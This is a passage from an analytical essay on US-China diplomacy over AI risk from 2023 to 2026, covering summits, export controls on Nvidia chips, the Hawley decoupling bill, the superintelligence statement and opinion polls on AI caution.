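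Kissinger and Allison recognised some ways in which the nuclear comparison fails. Private companies develop AI, anyone can copy software, and the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Jake Sullivan, who had to try something like their plan as Biden's national security adviser, later described further difficulties in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He points out that inspectors can count missiles, but would find it much harder to count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. One model may serve both medical research and weapons design. Governments also knew roughly what a nuclear weapon would do, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is a few years away or AI will spread slowly over decades. Sullivan concludes that talks should begin at once, because nuclear arms control also took years to build, though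 a sceptic could see the same difficulties as a reason to expect little from the talks.

### Bletchley, Woodside and Geneva

In October 2023, before the two governments met on AI, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, joined two Chinese counterparts, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, to convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), participants from both countries called for joint action against unacceptable risks from advanced AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had held Track II talks on AI in national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit those talks with helping to lay the groundwork for official ones.

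Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. China signed the resulting declaration on cooperation against the risks of frontier AI, alongside the United States, the European Union and about 25 other countries, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) recounts. The signatories took on no specific duties, but China had officially joined a discussion of catastrophic risk that a few months earlier had mostly taken place among Western researchers.

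Two weeks later, Biden and Xi held the meeting that Kissinger and Allison had asked for, in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a channel for emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Official talks were to follow.

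The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported that US officials had told reporters beforehand that American policies were not up for negotiation, though one said that communication about critical risks "can make the world safer".

Each government published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no examples. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs, said that China had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" and that the United Nations should lead in governing AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten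 and Chan, 2024) noted that such a role for the UN could sideline the United States. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for another meeting.

American participants mostly blame the Chinese delegation. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and soon turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The Americans rejected a "chips for safety" trade, raised in 2024, in which Washington would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

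The mismatch may have been less complete than that. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but the White House's list of participants includes China's science ministry, its internet regulator and its industry ministry. Sullivan offers a better explanation. He says that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also says that they felt much less urgency than the Americans because they were thinking about using AI across the economy, not about systems that escape control. Nineteen months after the export controls, the Chinese had some reason for suspicion, and they had come to discuss a subject that the Americans had ruled out.

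The Geneva talks give some support to people who doubted that China would accept limits on AI, since Chinese officials were not worried enough in 2024 to discuss them seriously. But the talks did not test whether China would join a mutual slowdown, because neither government's account suggests that the Americans offered to slow anything down themselves. Contact on AI safety became more selective after the meeting. That November, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs.

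### The understanding on nuclear weapons

The governments did agree on one point, which Biden and Xi affirmed at their last meeting, in Peru in November 2024: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) had earlier quoted Paul Scharre, a military AI expert at the Center for a New American Security, calling this "a low bar to clear", since the United States had already made the pledge on its own in 2022.

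Even so, the agreement took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan says Chinese officials were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risks, and that China had to differ publicly from a partner, Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides negotiated only over when and how to announce the principle.

Later accounts often describe the understanding as broader than it was. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) refers to not giving AI control of the weapons systems. Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use the weapons. Either military could still let AI analyse warnings of an attack or recommend targets, and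 so shape what a president believes when deciding. The text provides for no inspections or other verification.

Sullivan valued the agreement as a "breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could agree on something about AI while competing. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. The governments did not agree to hold further talks until 2026.

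### The case for winning first

Three weeks after the Geneva meeting, Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays of about 165 pages. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company dismissed him that spring, and he was starting an investment firm focused on advanced AI. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run huge numbers of these systems to speed up their research, he argued, and superintelligence might follow within about a year.

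If so, Aschenbrenner argued, a lead of a year or less could bring a decisive military advantage, because superintelligent systems would rapidly invent weapons that older forces could not resist. Schmidt had left this premise unstated. Aschenbrenner also expected China to compete hard once its leaders understood what was at stake, and feared that it would steal the American companies' secrets, which he thought were badly protected. He wanted the companies to secure their laboratories and expected the US government to take over AI development in some form.

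He took the danger of losing control seriously, and it was one of his reasons for wanting a lead. A country two years ahead could use some of that time to work on safety during the most dangerous phase, but a two-month lead would be too short. He argued that a treaty would be unstable. A country that cheats on nuclear arms reductions needs a long time to build enough weapons to win a war, but one that cheats when AI is improving itself might need only months to gain a winning advantage. He proposed waiting until it was clear that the United States would win, then offering China a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits.

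Aschenbrenner disagreed with Kissinger and Allison about when a rival is most likely to accept limits. Kissinger and Allison wanted to start negotiating before either side knew who would come out ahead. The Geneva talks suggest that this may be too early for a government that doesn't yet believe in the danger. Aschenbrenner preferred to wait, but a Chinese government that expects to lose permanently might sabotage the American effort or start a war to stop it. His plan also assumes that the American lead will be large enough to leave time for safety work, and that American leaders will choose to use the time that way. Amodei's October 2024 essay also favoured building a lead for democracies before offering their rivals a share of the benefits.

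The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, soon endorsed the argument for a race. It issued its annual report on November 19, 2024, three days after Biden and Xi met in Peru. The report's leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks. They wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud computing and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies those companies need.

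The name recalls the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb, which began out of fear of a German bomb programme that turned out to have made little progress. It was also uncertain whether China was racing to AGI in 2024. Sullivan says that Chinese leaders were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning they were less convinced that AGI would transform everything. Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that China saw several races and focused on using AI in manufacturing and robots. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China had chosen a different goal. He thinks it fell behind because it lacked computing power. If he is right, China would have pursued AGI as soon as it had the chips, which is an argument for export controls as much as for an American crash programme.

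### What voters told pollsters

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024 and gave the results to TIME, which reported that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without rules at home. A poll by America's New Majority Project, which the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich founded, seems to conflict with that finding. It reported that a plurality of Americans, 43 percent, thought China becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk than rapid development at home. The published summary gives neither a date nor a sample size, but the poll probably dates from 2023 or 2024, because the summary mentions the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" as a possible inspiration for future laws.

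The figures are much closer than the headlines. In the table, "caution" and "speed" stand for the options described in each row.

| Sponsor | Choice | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute | Use the US lead to stop any country building a powerful system, through safety limits and testing, or build fast to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
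| America's New Majority Project | Policies that limit rapid AI development in the US, or policies that allow it | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project | The same choice, after considering the threat of a Chinese lead | 50% | 33% |

Half of respondents in both polls prefer caution when the choice involves China. People can also fear a Chinese lead more than fast American development and still want limits on American development. The question that produced the 43 percent figure asked people to compare two risks, while the other questions asked what the government should do.

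Each sponsor chose wording that helped its side. The AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which few people would oppose. America's New Majority Project asked respondents about development, brought up the threat of China, then asked again. The 14-point rise in support for speed shows that the argument can move people, but some respondents may only have given the answer the interviewer seemed to want. Nobody can separate the two effects, because the poll had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. Even after the prompt, more people wanted limits than speed, and this result is more persuasive because it runs against the sponsor's message.

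The institute reported a margin of error of 3.4 points, which is far too small to explain the 27-point gap between its two options on China, though the wording might explain some of it.

These answers show caution but not support for cooperation. Half of the institute's respondents chose an option in which the United States would use its advantage to prevent "any country" from building a powerful system, which sounds more like enforcement by the leader than an agreement between equals. Sixty-three percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. In the other poll, 74 percent of respondents, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. Neither poll's published results include a question about whether both countries should slow down if inspectors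 could verify that they were doing so.

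## 2025: the government commits to winning the race while voters prefer caution

### How Washington read DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and that anyone could download for free. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, apparently at a fraction of the cost. A week later, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Meyer (2025) reported that the administration, which had just announced a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure, seemed as surprised as investors.

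Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" and told American companies to focus on "competing to win". But according to Silicon UK's *Trump Says DeepSeek Is AI ‘Wake-Up Call’*, he also considered the cheap model "very much a positive development", because American companies could learn to save money the same way.

The reaction in Congress was harsher. On January 29, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Trump's national security adviser (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They disputed some commentators' claim that DeepSeek proved export controls had failed, replying that the company's founder had called the American chip embargo a major obstacle. They added that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's H800 and H20, chips designed to fall just outside the export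 rules then in force. They asked the administration to consider restricting the H20, keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies and critical infrastructure, and policing shipments through countries such as Singapore.

Their evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips is good, because a company that complains about a shortage probably has one. But DeepSeek had nearly caught up anyway, so the controls had slowed China less than their designers hoped, whether because of loopholes or clever engineering.

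DeepSeek also weakened the case for an American pause. A pause had looked safer in 2023, when specialists estimated that China was at least two years behind. The smaller gap could equally be a reason to negotiate, because a country with a short lead cannot count on having time to make AI safe before its rival catches up. Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Trump did not take up that possibility. The Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* described a "Sputnik" moment, the comparison Eric Schmidt had used in 2017. In Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, an AI policy lobbyist said he saw "no signs of easing up" in the talk of export controls and outpacing adversaries.

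### A bill to forbid joint research

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went furthest. On the day of the committee's letter, he introduced a bill to separate the two countries' AI industries. "America cannot afford to empower our greatest adversary," he said in his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025).

The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban trade in AI technology with China after 180 days. After a year, it would ban American investment in Chinese AI companies that help the Chinese military, build surveillance tools or take part in human rights abuses. It would also bar Americans from researching AI "in collaboration with" any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body, and from sending research information directly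 to one. An organisation that broke the research rules could face a fine of $100 million, and an individual $1 million.

The bill contains no exception for safety research. Read literally, it would bar American and Chinese scientists from studying together how to stop a model from escaping its operators' control, and it would bar an American laboratory from sending a Chinese one its tests for dangerous capabilities. Hawley's statement is about money, data and Chinese power, so he may not have had such work in mind.

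Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would stifle American innovation and damage the technical dominance Hawley wanted to protect. Critics did not defend cooperation with China for its own sake. The latest action listed by the legislative tracker wtfvote.us is the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee (*Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, 2025). One senator introduced the bill and nobody voted on it, so it is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole believed. The leaders of both parties on the committee that wrote the letter at least supported its milder form of separation, which would keep Chinese models off government systems.

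### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's position on February 11 at a summit in Paris, part of the series begun at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". According to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he added that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

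Vance spent most of the speech complaining about European regulation (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He also said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, spy on people and censor speech, and promised to protect American AI and chips from them (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He warned other governments against working with such countries on AI (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*). He conceded only that not "all concerns about safety go out the window", which Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

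More than 60 countries, including China, signed a joint statement at the Paris summit, and The Washington Times (2025) noted that the United States did not. Both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration fifteen months earlier. The US position had changed, but the Paris statement was broad and non-binding, and Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign. A government could reject the statement and still want an arrangement with Beijing about catastrophic risks, though Vance gave no hint that the US government wanted one.

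### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, begins by claiming that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. The introduction, signed by Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, calls the AI race America's to win and compares it to the space race.

The plan presents China as a competitor and a threat. The administration wanted to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI standards, extend export controls to parts for chip-making machines, and press allies to adopt the same controls. It would test Chinese models for propaganda and backdoors. It also wanted to explore features that reveal an advanced chip's location, so that officials could enforce the embargo by catching smugglers. Inspectors checking a mutual slowdown could use the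 same technology to find undeclared data centres.

The plan is less dismissive of safety than Vance's speech. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood" and proposes a research programme on interpreting and controlling them. It warns that such models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it assigns a government testing centre to evaluate the models. It adds that the dangers in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

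If China will soon have models with the same dangerous abilities, American safeguards alone will not keep those abilities from terrorists. This could have been a reason to propose talks with China, but the administration instead concluded that its own agencies should study the dangers early. The plan does call for international work on one safety measure, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and it names allies and partners for that work.

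China published its own plan the same week. Just Security found that it called for a "widely recognized safety governance framework" and avoided naming the United States, while the United States used its plan to accuse China of bending international rules. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* called the two visions "starkly contrasting". This difference in tone is weak evidence about which government would accept a limit. China gives up little by praising a global framework, and at Geneva in 2024 its delegates had shown hardly any interest in runaway AI.

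In September, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The next day the UN launched a yearly dialogue on AI governance, whose subjects include safe development (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). Axios (2025) concluded that after an AI disaster, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond. But Kratsios was objecting to international authority over AI, which a deal between two governments would not create, so the administration could still open its own talks with Beijing, as it did in 2026.

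### Two ways to win with Nvidia's chips

People who saw AI as a race disagreed over whether Nvidia should sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had made the chip weak enough to sell there legally under Biden's rules. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped the sales, as Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had wanted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on July 10, and within days the company announced that the government had promised to license the sales.

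Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on television. He wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. He ranked the H20 about fourth among Nvidia's chips (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and opposed selling China the best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He worried about Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," he said (The National, 2025).

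Politicians in both parties disagreed with Lutnick. In a letter of July 18, Moolenaar argued that Lutnick should have compared the H20 with Chinese chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The H20 may be poor beside Nvidia's newest chips, but it was far better than anything China could make in quantity, especially for running a finished model. A Commerce official had estimated that Huawei could produce about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. American companies expected to install more than 14 million AI chips that year, and one data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI already held over 200,000. On those figures, Huawei could not have replaced the missing H20s soon.

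Ten days later, twenty national security specialists wrote to Lutnick, calling the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" (ARI, 2025). They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and a former defence official from the Obama administration. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked Lutnick in a letter released on July 29 to imagine President Truman giving the Soviet Union nuclear material to build more bombs (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2025).

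The two camps' positions were closer than they sounded. Moolenaar agreed that selling H20s would spread American technology and pay for American research, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). He wanted a limit on chip exports that would stay slightly above the best China could make. Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead" of what China could make. They disagreed about how large a step the H20 was and whether the benefits to Nvidia outweighed the benefits to the Chinese military.

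The dependence argument works only if Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, as DeepSeek's history suggests they do, and Beijing lets them buy. But Beijing had been trying for years to escape its reliance on American technology. The research firm Rhodium Group thought this aim was incompatible with the administration's hope of keeping China dependent. TechRadar soon carried reports that Chinese officials found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting and tightened their own restrictions on the H20. Michael Sobolik, of the Hudson Institute, added that American companies had for decades accused Chinese firms of stealing their technology and then competing with them. Withholding chips also has a drawback, because it hurts China most at first and gives Huawei guaranteed customers while it improves.

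By December Huang wanted to sell China better chips. He told reporters before a meeting with senators that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first, but that Nvidia could not keep offering China degraded ones because "they won't accept that" (Fortune, 2025). If China buys only chips that are nearly as good as America's, the United States must give up more of its lead each year to keep China dependent on American chips. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Pottinger dismissed the idea that such sales would discourage Chinese rivals as a "fantasy" (BusinessWorld, *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, January 2026).

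Lutnick and Huang wanted to trade with China, but that did not make them supporters of working with it on AI safety. Analysts on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* observed that supporters and opponents of chip sales feared the same result, "a weaker US, and a stronger China", and differed over how to prevent it. Neither camp asked China to test its models, report accidents or accept a limit. The debate came closest to identifying a shared danger when Jordan Schneider, the programme's host, mentioned the argument that selling chips made in Taiwan to China gives it more reason not to start a war there.

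People who opposed the sales did not necessarily oppose an agreement. Slotkin's comparison fits this point, since Washington never gave Moscow bomb material but still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with it. A supporter of a mutual slowdown might back strict controls to have something to offer in negotiations.

In 2024 American officials refused to ease chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. In 2025 the administration eased them in exchange for minerals. Lutnick said that July that the H20 chip sales were part of the negotiations over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025).

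### The statement against superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released a new statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

The signatories drew more attention than the call for a prohibition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck beside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, the highest-ranking military officer under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed, along with evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. More than 800 people had signed at the release, according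 to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, and the Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000. The center called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The statement does not mention China or say which governments should impose the ban, how anyone would check on a foreign laboratory, or what the United States should do if another country went ahead. The introductory paragraph, which *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) reproduces, is about the stated goals of leading AI companies. A signatory could therefore have had in mind either a unilateral slowdown under American law or a treaty with inspectors. Bannon, a fierce opponent of the Chinese government, and Rice, who had conducted diplomacy with it, could both sign without agreeing on which of these they wanted.

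Some signatories leaned towards a common effort. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on arms control in Obama's White House, called AI that matches or exceeds human ability "a common challenge for all of humanity". Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the Chinese scientists who had helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also signed. They do not speak for Beijing, but their signatures are evidence that some people in China share the concern. Stuart Russell of Berkeley described the text as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

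The statement is therefore good evidence that by late 2025 well-known people on the right and the left, including some from national security, feared superintelligence. It does not show how many of them would have supported an agreement with China. Its vagueness probably helped attract signatories, as it had for the one-sentence warning of 2023, although this time they committed themselves to stopping something.

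### Busan

Eight days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour and forty minutes in Busan, South Korea. China had announced sweeping new controls on rare earths that month, and Trump had threatened a 100 percent tariff in reply.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) covers rare earths, soybeans, fentanyl, tariffs and port fees, but does not mention AI. As one of its concessions, the United States agreed to suspend for one year a rule that had extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. According to Kurtenbach's *Trump boasts after 'amazing' meeting with Xi* (2025), Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about chips, and that China would discuss purchases with Nvidia, though not of its newest chips, Blackwell.

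According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), an account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said there was "good potential" for the two countries to work together on AI and other issues, including illegal immigration, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. He did not say whether he meant AI safety, trade or research. In describing what the presidents agreed, the account names the economy, trade and energy, but not AI.

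AI safety either did not come up or did not matter enough for either government to report it. Neither government's account includes the 2024 understanding on human control over nuclear weapons. Xi's remark gave Trump's officials some opening to respond, but they did not do so publicly that week. Still, the meeting was held to stop a trade war, and leaving a subject off a crowded agenda is weaker evidence of opposition than rejecting a proposal about it.

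### What voters told Gallup and Fox News

Voters were more cautious than their government. In 2025 Gallup and Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults, drawn from a panel that Gallup recruits at random. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent wanted AI developed as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

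Fox News asked registered voters a similar question between December 12 and 15, 2025, but named China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten chose the careful approach. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,001 people drawn at random from a national voter file, most of them by telephone, and reported a margin of error of 3 points.

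| | Gallup | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| **Caution** | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI carefully, to manage potential risks to the US: about 8 in 10 |
| **Speed** | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules: 9% | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China: about 2 in 10 |
| **Unsure** | 11% | Not reported |

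Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. In Gallup's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. Fox found majorities for caution in every group it reported, though men, conservatives and people over 65 were more inclined to press ahead. The results are more believable because the sponsors, an organisation devoted to American competitiveness and a network with a conservative audience, had no obvious reason to want them.

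The wording still favored caution. Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are, and did not ask which rules people meant. It also combined safety with data security, so someone concerned only about their medical records would have chosen the same answer as someone who feared human extinction. In the Fox question, the careful option included a purpose that few would reject, and voters who thought careful development was the best way to beat China had no option that expressed this view.

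A slightly smaller share chose speed in the Fox poll than in the two earlier polls in which people weighed caution against the risk of a Chinese lead, where 23 and 33 percent chose it. The three polls used different questions, so the lower share does not show that fear of China was fading.

The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the October statement. In the poll, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on the basis of the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95 percent also includes people who are unsure or who want to race under some regulation.

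None of these questions was about an agreement with China. That matters because most Americans who wanted safety rules also wanted the United States to lead. In the same Gallup survey, 79 percent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent wanted rules, at least 59 percent of adults (80 + 79 − 100) must have wanted both. Some may have thought that safety rules would slow development only a little, or that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. The second belief cannot have been very common, since only 12 percent thought the United States was moving ahead and 22 percent thought it was falling behind.

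Gallup asked about cooperating with allies and friendly countries but did not include China as an option. Forty-two percent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a few of the closest allies, and 14 percent wanted the United States to work alone. Respondents who picked the broad coalition may have seen it as a way to keep the peace or as a way to beat China.

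A respondent who ranks "only the US slows" last could still choose caution in the Gallup or Fox poll, because she thinks careless AI endangers Americans no matter who else builds it. She could also oppose any agreement with China because she expects its government to cheat. Most respondents in the earlier poll for Newt Gingrich's organisation also distrusted Beijing.

Voters' caution removes one obstacle to a mutual slowdown with China. A president who agreed to one would have to tell Americans that their AI would improve more slowly, and most had already said they could accept this for the sake of safety. They were much less sure whom to trust to oversee AI. In a Fox poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and only 11 percent the president, who would have to negotiate any agreement with Xi.

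## 2026: the Trump administration opens AI talks but rejects limits

When 2026 began, American and Chinese officials had held no formal talks on AI since the Geneva meeting of May 2024. The Trump administration had a plan to win the AI race but had not proposed discussing the dangers of AI with China. By late November Trump had talked about AI with Xi at three summits, and their governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump had also spoken against limits on AI several times, once a few hours before he received Xi at the White House.

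### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, could create cybersecurity risks around the world. US officials then told reporters that the United States would raise its concerns about AI at the summit and explore opening a new channel for regular talks on the subject. They did not say what the concerns were, according to *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star.

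The administration had predicted in its 2025 action plan that foreign adversaries would soon have models with the same dangerous abilities as American ones. Mythos made the prediction more pressing, because if Anthropic could build a model that threatened computer networks everywhere, Chinese companies probably could too.

The change came despite little goodwill over AI. In April the White House had announced measures against "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. American companies accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this with their models. Late that month Beijing ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup.

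After two days of meetings, Trump told reporters on his plane, "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails." When a reporter asked which guardrails, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The two countries had no standard set of safeguards, so it is unclear what he meant. He was more doubtful on Fox News, where he wanted "some guardrails" but found it "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

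Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The aim was modest, since both governments would suffer if terrorists or criminals obtained such a model, and neither would have to slow its own companies to prevent it. Bessent said Mythos was a large jump in ability and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He did not want to "stifle innovation", and he pointed out that American companies had worked with the government voluntarily.

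China was the first to announce an agreement. On May 19, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He gave no date for the dialogue. The White House had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* appeared that week. Both sides had confirmed that the presidents discussed AI and that officials would talk, but only China had described this as a formal agreement.

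Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed controls on chip exports. At Geneva in 2024, Chinese complaints about those controls had taken up much of the meeting. In Beijing, the Americans were able to discuss AI safety without making concessions on chip exports, at least in public.

### Bessent's argument from the lead

In the CNBC interview, Bessent also gave America's lead in AI as a reason for the coming talks on safeguards. He called the United States "the undisputed leader" and said the Chinese were "substantially behind us", though he added that they had a very advanced AI industry. He left one sentence unfinished, so some of his reasoning is missing, but he seems to have meant that the leading country can discuss safety without looking weak or fearing that its rival will use the talks to get ahead.

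The timing does not fit this explanation well. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved little, and in 2025, when the administration showed no interest in talks. Something other than the lead must explain why the administration changed course in the spring of 2026, although the lead may have made the change easier to defend at home.

A lead also helps with some agreements and hinders others. That spring, Epoch AI estimated that the United States was seven months ahead. The table shows how much of a seven-month lead would remain under four arrangements, and how much of a two-month lead.

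| Arrangement | Starting lead of 7 months | Starting lead of 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Only the US tests each model for 3 extra months | 4 | −1 |
| Both countries test each model for 3 extra months | 7 | 2 |
| Both halt where they stand | 7 | 2 |
| Both halt at the same level of ability | 0 | 0 |

A country with a long lead can take precautions alone and still stay ahead, and a rule that makes both countries wait doesn't shrink its lead. A halt is more difficult. If both countries may advance only to the same level of ability, the leader loses its whole lead once the rival reaches that level. The leader would prefer that both stop where they are, but this would keep China in second place for as long as the agreement lasted. Jake Sullivan found that Chinese officials suspected a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability, and a halt of this kind would give them good reason for that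 suspicion.

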